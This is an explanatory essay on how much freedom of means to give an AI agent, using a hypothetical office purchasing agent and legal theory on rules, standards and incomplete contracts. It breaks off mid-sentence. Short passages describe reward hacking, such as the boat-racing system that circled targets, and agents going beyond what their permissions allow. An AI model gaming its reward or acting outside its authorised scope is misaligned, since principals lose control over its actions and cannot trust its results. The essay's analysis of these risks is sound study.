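# How much freedom to give an AI agent in choosing its means: rules, standards and discretion

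## What is being chosen when an AI agent is given freedom of means?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to reach a goal that someone has set for it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The term "principal" comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, and in which the "agent" is the one who acts. Any principal has to decide how tightly to specify what the agent may do. Lawyers and economists have studied that decision for decades in cases where the agents were judges, officials, employees and contractors.

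In a complicated enough environment, nobody can list every acceptable action or every constraint for an agent, whether the agent is a person or a program. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this under-specification. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, argued that no set of "if-then" rules written in advance could provably direct good AI behaviour, and looked to legal standards as a way to carry shared expectations into unforeseen situations. Contracts have the same gaps, and economists call such contracts incomplete. However, a human agent agrees to the relationship and may be liable for overstepping it, as Riedl and Desai point out, and neither is true of software. A legal argument that relies on the fear of liability therefore needs to be reworked before it applies to an AI agent.

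### An office and its purchasing agent

Suppose an office of forty people has an AI agent buy its supplies. The office is the principal. The agent's goal is to keep the office stocked with paper, toner and coffee, and to replace chairs when they break. It has a browser, an email account and a company payment card.

The purchasing agent's action space is the set of actions it is technically able to take, and with those tools it is enormous. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that "computer use" agents, which work through an ordinary computer and browser, can do anything a human can do with the same equipment. The purchasing agent could order from any shop on the web, sign the office up for three years of coffee deliveries, or email the floor plan to a supplier. A permission is an authorisation to take an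 action or a class of actions, and the office would presumably permit only a small part of what the agent can do. The agent's freedom of means is the range of ways to pursue its goal that its permissions leave open.

IMDA runs ability and permission together, defining the action space as the range of actions an agent is "permitted to take", given its tools and the transactions it can execute. That does no damage where the tools enforce the permission. But if the office writes its list of vendors into the agent's instructions and leaves the card working everywhere, the two come apart, and only the agent's reading of its instructions stands between them. (Security engineers try to close the gap with least privilege, the principle that an actor should hold only the permissions its task needs.)

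The office might write its limits as a rule or as a standard. A rule is a limit whose author settles its content before the agent acts, such as "these twelve vendors, at most $500 an order". A standard, such as "what the office reasonably needs, at a fair price", is a limit whose content someone works out when applying it to a case.

An agent that is free to choose its means can use what it learns on the job, such as which vendor has run out of toner and who sells the same paper for less. Its mistakes can also do more damage, because it could place a wrong order with any shop, for any amount up to the card's limit.

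### What makes a limit a rule

Kaplow (1997) gives the definition by timing in *General Characteristics of Rules*, and complains that usage varies greatly and that writers often mix up logically distinct issues. In Kaplow's pollution example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

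*Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) distinguishes rules from standards by what the decision-maker has to do. Under a rule, an official checks whether certain easily distinguishable facts are present and responds in a fixed way. A standard refers directly to an aim of the law, such as good faith or reasonableness, so the judge must find the facts and then assess them against that aim.

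The two definitions classify most limits the same way, but not all. "At most $500" is a rule under both. But if everyone knows that a court will rely on a particular government study of dangerous chemicals, Kaplow counts the vague prohibition as essentially a rule, whatever its wording. The office could also effectively turn a standard into a rule by accident. If the finance manager checks every invoice against one online catalogue, and the agent has access to that catalogue and to a note explaining the practice, then "a fair price" is a number the agent can look up. Kaplow's definition seems more useful for setting limits on software because it depends on what the agent can find out before it acts. It also makes the difference one of degree, so adding a partial list of examples to a standard makes it more like a rule.

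A court usually decides what a standard requires long after the event. The office can decide before any money leaves the account, because software can hold the agent's order until somebody has judged it. IMDA describes an arrangement of this kind, in which a human must approve payments above a preset amount. The preset amount is a rule, but the person approving a payment may well be applying a standard.

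Such mixtures are common in law too. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who tells an agent to send a document overnight, spend up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent chooses a carrier that charges $95 over the postal service, which charges $75, because the post has been unreliable lately. The spending limit and the deadline are rules. The choice of carrier falls under a standard, implied authority, which covers whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to need. A court would probably find that the agent was authorised to spend $95 but not $150.

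### Breadth, precision and timing

People who argue about how much freedom to give an agent are often arguing about three things at once: how many actions the limits allow (breadth), how finely the limits distinguish between cases (precision), and whether anyone has fixed their content before the agent acts (timing). A principal can change any one of these without changing the others.

Take breadth and timing. Kennedy calls generality and "ruleness" "logically independent", and shows it with pairs. An age of majority of 21 for all purposes is a more general rule than an age of 21 for making contracts. Reasonable care with "any dangerous instrumentality" is a more general standard than reasonable care with firearms. (Kennedy's generality measures how many situations a directive covers. For a permission, wide coverage means many allowed actions; for a prohibition, it means few.)

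The clearest case in software is permission to run "any shell command". A shell is a text interface through which a program can run almost anything on a computer, including commands that delete files or send them elsewhere. The permission is a precise rule, since a checker can apply it without judgement by establishing that the action is a shell command, but it limits almost nothing. By contrast, the office could tell its agent that it may buy a reasonable substitute when the usual toner is out of stock. That is a standard, because nobody has said in advance which cartridges count as reasonable, yet it covers perhaps a handful of purchases a year.

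A rule can be more precise than a standard. Precision is easier to confuse with timing, because a standard sounds as though it must take everything into account, but Kaplow argues that this assumes adjudicators with virtually unlimited resources. In a negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions many expert studies. Tax codes, which are rules, draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked how much tax a person ought to pay. The same could easily happen in the office. If the manager applies "what the office reasonably needs" by glancing at the monthly total, the standard is cruder in practice than a schedule with a price ceiling for each of three hundred items.

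| Limit | Actions allowed | Cases distinguished | Content fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shell command | Almost everything a computer can do | None | Before the act |
| These twelve vendors, at most $500 an order | Many small orders | By vendor and amount | Before the act |
| A price ceiling for each of 300 catalogue items | Orders from one catalogue | Item by item | Before the act |
| What the office reasonably needs, at a fair price | Any sensible purchase | As finely as the reviewer bothers to | On application |
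| A reasonable substitute when the usual toner is out of stock | A few orders a year | As finely as the reviewer bothers to | On application |

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue in *On the Virtues of Simple Standards* that a standard can produce finely varied behaviour even when courts apply it crudely, without distinguishing between people. People differ in what they believe the standard requires of them, and this variation is useful if their beliefs match what the law would ideally ask of each person. This may not help with AI agents, because a thousand offices running copies of one model may get much the same reading of "fair price".

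The dimensions are logically independent, but Kennedy notes several ways they affect one another in practice. The wider a rule's scope, the worse it fits its purpose. Many narrow rules each fit better, but they create more disputes about which rule governs. A legal system with separate ages for voting, drinking, driving and marrying will have more borderline disputes than one with a single age of 18. Similarly, an office that sets one spending ceiling for stationery and another for electrical goods will have to decide which applies to an electric stapler. Standards tend to accumulate small rules as people apply them. For example, once the manager has turned down scented candles and told the agent so, the standard "what the office reasonably needs" includes a rule about them.

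Keeping the dimensions apart helps people ask for the change they need. Someone worried about an agent's reach may ask for "clear rules" and get "any shell command", which is clear but doesn't limit the agent's reach. Someone who finds the vendor list too rigid may conclude that the whole list must be dropped, when the narrow standard about toner would have solved the problem.

### Means and ends

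How an agent may act is a separate matter from what it should achieve. In *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a design standard prescribes a method, while a performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the method to whoever must comply. ("Standard" here means any requirement, not the opposite of a rule.) The result can be stated loosely or tightly. In the paper's example, a regulation might require that vegetation beside railway track "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", which is a standard in the sense that contrasts with a rule, or that it "remains at least three feet away", which is a rule. Both leave the railway free to choose whether to mow, spray or bring in goats.

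The case for prescribing results is that those who must comply can pick the cheapest method and take up better ones as they appear. US federal agencies have been under a presidential order since the early 1990s to "specify performance objectives" whenever feasible, and The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* attributes this to these theoretical advantages. As of 2002, however, few studies had measured whether performance standards work better, according to the officials and researchers whose workshop Coglianese and colleagues summarise. They also recognised that the approach depends on being able to observe the result. An inspector can measure a smokestack's emissions continuously, but has to predict the risk of a reactor meltdown. The office is in the same position. It can count the reams of paper in the cupboard, but it can't wait to see whether the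 card number leaks, so it would do better to prescribe a method for handling the number, such as never entering it anywhere except a vendor's payment page.

The more distant a stated result is, the more freedom it leaves in choosing the means. An airline has much more to decide under a duty to prevent injuries from air crashes than under a duty to have enough engine power to climb quickly. In a later presentation, Coglianese calls these macro and micro targets. A macro target is the ultimate problem, and a micro target is one contributor to it. For the purchasing agent, "never fewer than ten reams in the cupboard" is a micro target and "keep the office productive" is a macro target. Under the macro target, buying supplies becomes one means among many, and the agent could reasonably conclude that the office needs a second printer or fewer meetings.

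Freedom of ends is the right to decide which goals to pursue. The office never formally granted it, but a principal who states a very general goal leaves the agent to choose all the smaller goals beneath it. The distinction between means and ends is therefore only as clear as the principal's description of the end.

The common law draws a similar line to tell employees from independent contractors. In 1985 the Community for Creative Non-Violence, a Washington organisation working to end homelessness, commissioned a statue about homeless people from a sculptor named Reid. He worked in a studio in Baltimore, and members of the group visited several times to check on progress, according to the facts on FindLaw. A dispute over the copyright led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Community for Creative Non-Violence et al. v. Reid* (1989), which depended on whether Reid had been the group's employee.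 The Court held that he had not, even though the group had set the end and checked on the work. A later appeals court opinion on Justia restates the test, which considers the hiring party's right to control the "manner and means" of producing the work, along with other factors such as the hired party's occupation.

A US tax brochure, *Independent Contractor or Employee* (2020), lists "where to purchase supplies and services" among the instructions that bear on a worker's status. By that measure, the list of twelve vendors limits the purchasing agent's means, and an agent given only the goal of a full cupboard would look more like a contractor. These tests determine who owns a copyright or how someone pays tax, not how much control a principal should keep.

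### Purchases that the rule gets wrong

A limit is over-inclusive when it forbids harmless conduct and under-inclusive when it allows harmful conduct. Kennedy's example is again the age of majority. If it is set at 21 to protect people too immature to exercise free will, it excludes some who are mature at 19 and admits some who are still immature at 30.

The office's rule forbids some good purchases and allows some bad ones. Suppose an approved vendor offers a box of six toner cartridges for $540, which is cheaper per cartridge than buying them individually, and the office will use all six. The rule is over-inclusive because it forbids this order for exceeding $500. It is also under-inclusive because it allows the agent to order $480 worth of desk fans from the same vendor in November, when the office already has enough. A $500 ceiling would also have allowed a real purchase that Riedl and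 Desai cite, in which a shopping bot paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs.

Raising the ceiling to $600 allows the toner order but also a larger order of fans, and lowering it restricts both. A more detailed rule can avoid this tradeoff, which is one reason *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates the level of detail from the choice between rules and standards when discussing over- and under-inclusion. The office could allow $600 for toner and $60 for fans and still have a rule, but whoever writes it has to anticipate orders for fans.

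The standard "what the office reasonably needs, at a fair price" gives the right answer on both orders, even if nobody anticipated either. But an agent that wrongly concludes that the office is short of fans will still buy them under this standard, which sets no limit on the bill. Kennedy argues that adopting a rule means judging its built-in arbitrariness to be less serious than the arbitrariness and uncertainty of letting an official apply the underlying purpose case by case. Applying a purpose can be hard even when buying eggs. Riedl and Desai consider a grocery agent sent out just after an outbreak of bird flu, when the price of eggs has jumped but they are still a staple. The instruction "Obtain the items at the best cost" leaves unclear whether the agent should pay the higher price or come back without them. The office could try to settle such cases beforehand. Whether that is worthwhile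 depends on how much work it takes to write the limits and how often the cases arise, and Kaplow's economic analysis starts from this comparison.

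## When does it pay to write the limits in advance?

Working out a rule's limit in advance takes time or money, but it saves a little of either for everyone who uses the limit afterwards. In a 1992 article, Kaplow examines when these savings are likely to exceed the initial expense. Rules are typically more expensive to make than standards, but standards are typically more expensive for people to interpret when deciding how to act and for officials to apply when judging what those people did.

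Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes rules as requiring most of the work when lawmakers write them, and standards as requiring most of it later, when courts apply them. Lawmakers who want a numerical speed limit have to consider in advance driving at 75 miles an hour in dry weather, at the same speed in bad weather, at higher speeds in dry weather, and so on. If they write "no faster than is reasonable" instead, they can skip most of that work. A court then has to consider only the conditions one driver faced, but it has to repeat the work for each new driver.

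### Who finds out what the limit requires

Whether people behave differently under a rule than under a standard depends on whether they find out what the law requires. Kaplow considers each possibility separately, and a ban on releasing hazardous substances illustrates them. Suppose a small firm has a drum of used solvent, and the law either lists the banned substances or leaves a court to decide what counts as "hazardous".

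The firm might not look into the law, whether it is a rule or a standard, perhaps because a lawyer would cost more than the drum is worth. It then acts the same way under both, and the river is equally clean. In that case the rule saves money only at enforcement, when an official can check a list instead of hiring a toxicologist. Compiling the list is worthwhile if officials will use it often enough.

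A larger firm might take advice under either the rule or the standard, from an adviser who can predict what a court would decide. The firm would again behave the same way under both. But advice about the standard costs more, and every firm with a drum has to buy it, so the rule saves money on advice as well as on enforcement.

The remaining possibility is that the firm would read the list, which takes five minutes, but wouldn't pay for a prediction about the standard. Here the form of the law changes what happens to the solvent. Under the rule, the firm learns that its solvent is on the list and keeps it out of the river. Under the standard, it guesses. The main benefit of the rule is now better conduct, which could be worth far more than any saving in fees. (The firm actually spends less on legal research under the standard in this case, because it does none.)

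An AI agent could be in any of these positions. A purchasing agent that can read two years of the finance manager's decisions can probably predict what the manager will call a fair price. An agent told only to pay "a fair price" is closer to the firm that guesses, and a written price ceiling would change what it buys.

### A break-even point for the office

The comparison for the office fits on one line. Let P be the cost of drafting the limit, a the agent's cost of working out what the limit requires for one purchase, and e the cost of reviewing one purchase. Let q be the share of purchases that somebody reviews and n the number of purchases the limit will govern. The letters R and S mark the rule and the standard. If the agent informs itself under both and buys the same things, the rule is cheaper when

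P_R − P_S < n[(a_S − a_R) + q(e_S − e_R)]

The left side is the extra cost of drafting the rule, and the square brackets contain what the rule saves on an average purchase. Here are some invented figures:

| Cost | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the limit (P) | $6,000 | $500 |
| Agent's deliberation, per purchase (a) | $0.01 | $0.06 |
| Review, per purchase reviewed (e) | $5 | $15 |
| Share of purchases reviewed (q) | 2% | 2% |

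Drafting the rule costs $5,500 more. The rule saves $0.05 of deliberation on each purchase, plus $0.20 in review costs (2% of the $10 difference). The total saving is $0.25 a purchase, so the rule breaks even at 22,000 purchases.

An office of forty people that places 1,000 orders a year would need twenty-two years to reach the break-even point of 22,000 purchases. If a software supplier writes one default rule for a thousand such offices, together they reach it in about eight days. Frequency favours rules because the drafting cost stays the same however often people use the rule, while under a standard somebody has to pay for judgement every time. Korobkin adds that rules should lead to fewer court cases, because parties who can predict the same result have less reason to litigate. For the office, this means q might be lower under the rule, which would lower the break-even point.

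How much a rule saves depends on how closely the manager supervises the agent. If the manager plans to review every purchase, the rule saves $10.05 each time and breaks even after about 550 purchases. The office may therefore need a rule most when it trusts the agent least, even though it then has the least experience to draw on in writing one.

The $0.05 difference in deliberation costs doesn't have to favour the rule. Korobkin compares a standard that requires a manufacturer to weigh costs and benefits with one that requires it to do what others in its business do. Under the first, a manufacturer with waste to bury might have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood next to the landfill and the alternatives. Under the second, it probably only has to know its own trade, which may cost less than learning a complex rule. "Buy the brands we usually buy" is a standard of the second kind,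 and the agent could follow it by looking at last month's orders.

A principal can also wait to see which cases arise before writing rules for them. If the office saves each of the manager's rulings, like the one on scented candles, it has to work out only the questions that come up. The agent would still have to guess or ask the first time each one arose.

### When a rule fits badly

The calculation so far leaves out the difference between what the rule and the standard let the agent buy. The $500 ceiling forbids the good-value box of toner and allows the desk fans that nobody needs. If one purchase in fifty goes wrong in ways like these, at an average loss of $10, the loss is $0.20 per purchase. That reduces the rule's saving from $0.25 to $0.05 per purchase and raises the break-even point to 110,000 purchases. If the loss reached $0.25 per purchase, the rule would not recover its cost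 however much the office bought.

Kaplow argues that a rule's poor fit comes from its simplicity rather than from its being a rule. The office can therefore improve the fit by doing the extra work of writing a more detailed rule.

Suppose the office can spend $9,000 on a rule with separate ceilings for categories such as toner, paper and furniture, which reduces the loss from bad fit to $0.05 per purchase. This rule costs $8,500 more to draft than the standard but saves $0.20 per purchase, so it breaks even at 42,500 purchases, much sooner than the cheap rule. If the manager applies the standard crudely, some desk fans will get through under it too, so the cheap rule's $0.20 loss from bad fit should not all be counted against it.

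How much detail to buy is therefore a separate decision, which Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, treat as an optimisation problem. They suppose that a lawmaker chooses a degree of specificity, s, to maximise

N·V(s) − F(s) − N·C(s)

Here N is how often courts will apply the law, V is the law's value per application, F is the one-time cost of making it and C is the cost of each adjudication. More detail lowers C. It also raises V, because people can see more clearly what the law requires. But it raises F too, and each addition raises F by more than the last. The lawmaker should add detail until the cost of writing more equals the benefit it would bring over all N applications. Since that benefit grows with N, laws that courts apply often should be more specific.

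Fon and Parisi then add obsolescence to their model. When technology or prices change, a detailed provision loses its value sooner than a general one, so faster change favours less detail. If a law is used more often but its subject also changes faster, the two effects oppose each other and the model yields no general result. An office's three hundred price ceilings, for example, will lose their value when prices rise. If the ceilings last two years, only the purchases made in those two years count towards the break-even point.

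A complicated subject makes detailed rules harder to write, but it also makes each case harder to decide without them. On Fon and Parisi's assumptions, whether complexity calls for more detail or less should depend partly on N. This qualifies the common view that complicated matters are best left to standards. Tax is complicated, for example, but enough people pay it to justify writing detailed rules.

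Detailed provisions are also harder to add to a comprehensive civil code, because an amendment has to agree with everything else in the code. According to Fon and Parisi, the uneven detail of the French, Italian and German civil codes is consistent with their model. But they place rules and standards at opposite ends of a single scale of precision, whereas Kaplow wanted to separate precision from the choice between rules and standards. Their result is therefore more useful as advice on how finely to draw distinctions than on when to draw them.

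### When only the regulated know their costs

Kaplow's analysis assumes that a lawmaker can find out what the rule should contain by spending enough on research. But some of the relevant facts may be known only to the people the rule will bind. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold. More capital makes the banking system safer, but holding it costs some banks much more than others, and each bank knows only its own cost. The regulator must set one requirement, high or low, for all banks.

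With a rule, the regulator has to set the requirement using its initial estimate of those costs. With a standard, it can tell banks to take "due care" and set the requirement after seeing what they do. A bank with low costs will suspect that other banks have low costs too, so it expects a high requirement and raises its capital early. A bank with high costs expects a low requirement and waits. The regulator learns how many banks have low costs by counting those that moved early. Once it sets the requirement, any bank that held too little capital must pay to adjust, and one that held too much may choose to.

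Kotowski and colleagues give an example in which high capital brings a public benefit of 0.5 per bank and costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1. Adjusting later costs 0.05, and every possible proportion of low-cost banks is equally likely. The best rule is to leave capital low, which gains nothing. The standard gains an average of 0.076 per bank after deducting the cost of the banks' wrong guesses. The regulator gains less by waiting when it is less uncertain at the start. If extreme proportions of low-cost banks are less likely, for example, the gain falls to 0.046.

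This works because no single bank is large enough to affect the requirement. If there is only one bank, it knows that the regulator will draw conclusions from its behaviour. If the regulator took low capital as a sign of high costs and responded with a lenient requirement, a low-cost bank would hold low capital too, and low capital would no longer reveal a bank's costs. If adjustment is very expensive, the bank can keep its capital low and wait, because the regulator will not impose a change that costs more than it is worth. A rule prevents this because the regulator commits itself before the bank acts.

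A rule isn't always better when banks behave strategically. With a single bank, a standard works better for some intermediate adjustment costs. The bank starts with high capital, the regulator sets a low requirement, and only a bank with high costs finds it worth paying to reduce its capital, which is what the regulator wanted. Kotowski and colleagues also assume that enforcement is perfect and that nobody pays fines, so their model is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for deciding what a particular regulator should do.

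The purchasing agent resembles the single bank, because the manager learns what supplies cost mostly from the agent's own orders. Suppose the agent signs the office up for three years of coffee deliveries with a large cancellation fee. The manager thinks this is more than the office reasonably needs, but cancelling would cost more than keeping the contract. The manager therefore accepts the order instead of enforcing the standard, which can happen even if the agent didn't plan it.

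Holding orders until somebody has judged them avoids the cancellation fee, but it may remove some information. A bank that raises its capital early reveals something because it is risking money on its guess. The manager learns less from an agent's request for an expensive chair if no money is at risk. For cases with more than two options, Kotowski and colleagues suggest using a rule to exclude some options first and a standard to decide among the rest later. The office could forbid any contract longer than a month and judge shorter ones by what it reasonably needs.

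### What AI does to the costs

All of these figures assumed that people do the drafting and reviewing. AI makes both cheaper, and it isn't obvious whether this favors rules or standards. Suppose a language model drafts the office's rule and a person only checks it, so that the rule costs just $1,000 more than the standard. Suppose also that software reviews every purchase, and that under the standard each review costs $0.01 more and the agent's extra deliberation costs another $0.01. The rule then saves $0.02 a purchase and breaks even at 50,000 purchases, more than twice the original figure, because the savings per purchase fell by a larger factor than the cost of drafting. A loss of $0.02 a purchase from the rule's bad fit would cancel those savings.

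Nay (2023) goes further in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*. For people, rules take a lot of work to make but little to use. "For AI, this is flipped," Nay writes. He argues that standards take a lot of work to instil, because a model has to learn them from a great many examples. They then take little work to deploy, because the model can extend them to situations that nobody listed.

Nay's main example of a standard is fiduciary duty, the obligation of people such as trustees and investment advisers to act in their clients' interests. Suppose a client tells an AI financial adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. The adviser takes enormous risks, because a small chance of a fortune raises the average. The designers change the goal to maximising the probability that she has enough to live on comfortably. The adviser now makes her rich on paper, in assets she can't sell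 without making their price collapse. The designers could presumably go on correcting the goal for years. Nay proposes that the client add an instruction to serve as her fiduciary, which would let the adviser draw on court decisions about hundreds of thousands of actions by earlier fiduciaries.

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay counts validation as part of the work of instilling a standard, because somebody has to check that the model learned the right thing. The model doesn't have to learn rules, because engineers can add them to the surrounding system as ordinary software.

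That last point counts against the reversal. Running a program that compares $480 with $500 costs almost nothing, and certainly less than asking a language model whether $480 is fair. Nay's argument shows that a standard covers more cases, and that extending a rule to reach them takes more drafting. This is an important advantage in drafting and fit, but where a rule does cover the case, it still seems cheaper to apply than a standard, though by much less than before.

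The high upfront cost in this reversal falls mainly on the developer, which trains the model on thousands of court opinions and can spread the expense over all its customers. The office pays almost none of it. It writes "a fair price" in the instructions and relies on whatever understanding of fairness the model already has. For the office, then, a standard may be cheap both to write and to apply.

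Validation is harder to share, because the developer can't know what this manager considers fair. Suppose the office spends $5 per purchase checking the agent's judgement on 400 past purchases, which adds $2,000 to the cost of the standard. With the original figures for everything else, the rule costs $3,500 more to set up than the standard and breaks even at 14,000 purchases instead of 22,000.

Rules have a less obvious drawback when they become software, because the programmer must decide things the rule leaves open. Nay cites an experiment in which Shay and colleagues (2013) asked fifty-two programmers to automate simple speed limits. When the programs ran on the same driving data, they issued significantly different numbers and types of citations. A programmer has to decide, for example, whether a driver who goes over the limit, slows down and speeds up again gets one ticket or several.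 Similarly, someone must decide whether the office's $500 ceiling includes delivery charges and whether two orders placed a minute apart count as one. Still, once somebody has chosen a program, it will treat the same facts the same way every time, and the office can examine the choices built into it before the agent spends anything.

### Cheap application and correct application

A model that applies a standard cheaply may still apply it wrongly. Nay's own test consisted of thousands of questions, constructed from US court opinions, about whether conduct met fiduciary obligations. A model from OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper answered 27% correctly, which was worse than guessing. OpenAI's latest model in January 2023 reached 78%. Those models are now very old, and only testing can show how accurately current ones apply standards. But the objection requires only that some errors remain and that they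 do some harm.

The office's calculation can include them. Let d be the average loss per purchase from wrong results, whether they come from a rule that fits badly or from an agent that misjudges a standard. The rule is cheaper when

P_R − P_S < n[(a_S − a_R) + q(e_S − e_R) + (d_S − d_R)]

With the original figures, the crude rule's losses of $0.20 a purchase raised the break-even point from 22,000 purchases to 110,000. Suppose the agent also misjudges "a fair price" on one purchase in fifty when it follows the standard, at an average loss of $10. The standard then loses $0.20 a purchase too, and the break-even point returns to 22,000. As the other costs approach zero, the comparison depends almost entirely on whether the rule or the standard loses more money through mistakes.

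Review adds cost, but it is also how people discover that they have misread a standard. Nay counts it as an advantage that an AI system can learn a standard's meaning from past cases and apply it at once, without further adjudication. But if the office stops reviewing purchases because the agent seems to understand fairness, it saves money and loses its best way of finding out whether the agent does.

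Standards traditionally stay correct as circumstances change, but they may also lose this strength when a model learns them from past cases. Korobkin's example is a safety device that becomes cheaper over time. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it becomes wrong once the device is cheap enough, but a standard requiring cost-justified precautions stays right because courts apply it using current prices. A model that learned what toner should cost from three-year-old data may apply the standard using old prices unless it looks up new ones. Nay recognises that systems will need updates with recent data. That work has to be repeated, much like revising a rule.

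### A directive for every case

Casey and Niblett predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology would make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. A legislature would state a general objective, and machines would translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands. Anyone about to act would receive a "micro-directive", the command for their exact situation. For example, a driver would see a speed limit set for the current road, weather and time. Their companion paper, *Self-Driving Contracts*, extends the idea to contracts in which algorithms fill the gaps the parties left.

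A micro-directive is a rule by Kaplow's definition, since the driver knows its content before acting. It would also fit each case as closely as the most careful application of a standard. It would nearly eliminate both the losses from bad fit and the work of finding out what the law requires. For the purchasing agent, the finance manager might write "keep us stocked at a fair price", and a separate system would reply to each proposed order with a price limit, such as $547 for six toner cartridges today.

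The system that calculates the ceiling still needs an objective, though, and in Nay's example of the imaginary adviser, two reasonable-looking objectives in a row were wrong. A machine can work out an objective's consequences for a million cases without detecting that the objective is wrong. The system also needs data on how similar cases turned out. There will be plenty for printer paper and very little for an unusual repair, so frequency still matters, here because it determines how many examples are available.

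Private information is also a problem here. The purchasing agent may have information that the system setting the ceilings lacks, such as that a vendor is about to run out of stock. If the system instead uses the agent's past orders to set the ceilings, those orders influence the next ceiling, and the agent is again in the position of the single large bank.

Casey and Niblett's proposal was meant for people, who can't calculate the ideal speed for every bend in the road and would benefit from a machine that can. An AI agent may already be running the same kind of model that would write its directives. If one copy of a model sets the $547 ceiling and another places the order using the same information, the ceiling is just the agent's own judgement expressed as a number. It would catch slips, such as an extra zero on the order, but not a mistaken idea of what toner ought to cost, because both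 copies would share it. To do more than catch slips, the system that writes the directives needs information the agent lacks, such as the office's budget or the prices other offices paid last week.

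## Why does every list of permissions leave gaps, and what fills them?

Nobody manages to write a complete contingent contract, which would state what each party must do, and what reward follows, in every situation that could arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't expect a delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but the promise states neither exception. The purchasing agent's list of permissions is incomplete too, and lengthening it would not make it complete.

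### Where the gaps come from

Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the case. Suppose one of the twelve approved vendors goes bankrupt and a stranger buys its name and website. The agent still finds the name on its list, but the office never approved the new owner.

Other gaps are not worth the effort of closing. The office knows that the price of paper could double, and it could write a clause saying whether the agent should then buy less, change brands or wait. It could do the same for toner and coffee, but most of these clauses would never apply. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) summarises a model by the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry in which even a tiny drafting cost makes it best to leave a contract coarse. A contract that grades performance has to distinguish each grade from all the others. Ten grades make 45 pairs to distinguish and twenty make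 190, while each extra grade improves fewer decisions, and by a smaller amount.

Rinehart infers that AI should make contracts more complete, because it makes drafting cheap. In the model, though, some gaps remain as long as drafting costs anything at all. The cost of proving a breach has no such effect there, because the parties pay it only for what actually happens. (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on older work, do count costly enforcement among the causes of gaps.)

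Third, some facts, which economists call non-contractible, are too hard for an outsider to verify. The office wants chairs that will still be comfortable in three years. It can write "durable chairs" in the permission, but neither the agent nor the manager can check durability on the day of the order. Everyone in the office may agree that the new coffee tastes worse and still struggle to prove it to a court.

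A principal may also leave a gap on purpose. A manager whose office is about to move might say nothing about furniture until seeing the new floor plan.

### From contracts to AI agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, resembles an incomplete contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system learned to score more by circling the targets and never finishing. Designers leave things out of rewards for much the same reasons that people leave them out of contracts: they don't foresee a case, the engineering costs too much, or nobody knows how to make the system learn what they want. Better engineering can therefore reduce the gaps but probably can't remove them. Written instructions to an AI agent have gaps for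 the same reasons.

An incomplete reward function is only partly like an incomplete contract. A contract that omits vases leaves open what should happen to them, whereas a reward function that omits them gives a broken vase the same score as an intact one, so the system has no reason to avoid breaking one.

The paper's second premise is that human contracts work because law, custom and shared understanding supply the missing terms. In its example, a worker earns a fee for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows others would hold her responsible for breaking it. Implied terms also protect her, since she can assume she doesn't have to finish the job if the principal locks her out. In agency law, implied authority similarly fills gaps in what the principal has expressly authorized.

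Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust AI agent must also be able to find missing terms outside its own reward or instructions. A list of social norms would not be enough, since the right answer depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred and think that breaking it will harm their recovery. The agent therefore needs to predict how a community would judge an act, which differs from learning what its principal likes. The finance manager might be pleased if the agent ordered thirty chairs for a party and returned them the next day as faulty, but most people would call that cheating.

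Some evidence suggests that language models can supply missing contract terms. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and described an event that would have triggered it. They asked people and language models to predict the hidden term. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%, though they still did better than every human group. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

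The hidden terms were ones that somebody had foreseen and written down, so the test is weaker evidence about events that nobody imagined. A signed contract also gives a model much more information than a paragraph of instructions from an office manager. Still, the results suggest that the office can leave ordinary expectations to the model and should spend its drafting time on preferences that would surprise a stranger, such as refusing to buy from the director's brother-in-law.

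### Effort follows measurement

An agent can know about an implied term and still put little effort into fulfilling it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts, rewarding the parts that are easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on teaching creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite a repair shop that rewarded mechanics for completed repairs, which gave them a reason to mislead customers about what needed fixing.

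It can therefore be better to reward the measurable part of a task less strongly than one could, or not at all, as with a fixed salary for teachers. In a self-driving car, quick arrival is easy to reward but courtesy to other drivers is hard to reward, so a strong reward for speed may make the car drive less courteously.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI systems. Suppose that some quality of the work has weight w for the principal and that the evaluation rewards it with weight r. The agent behaves as if its weight were

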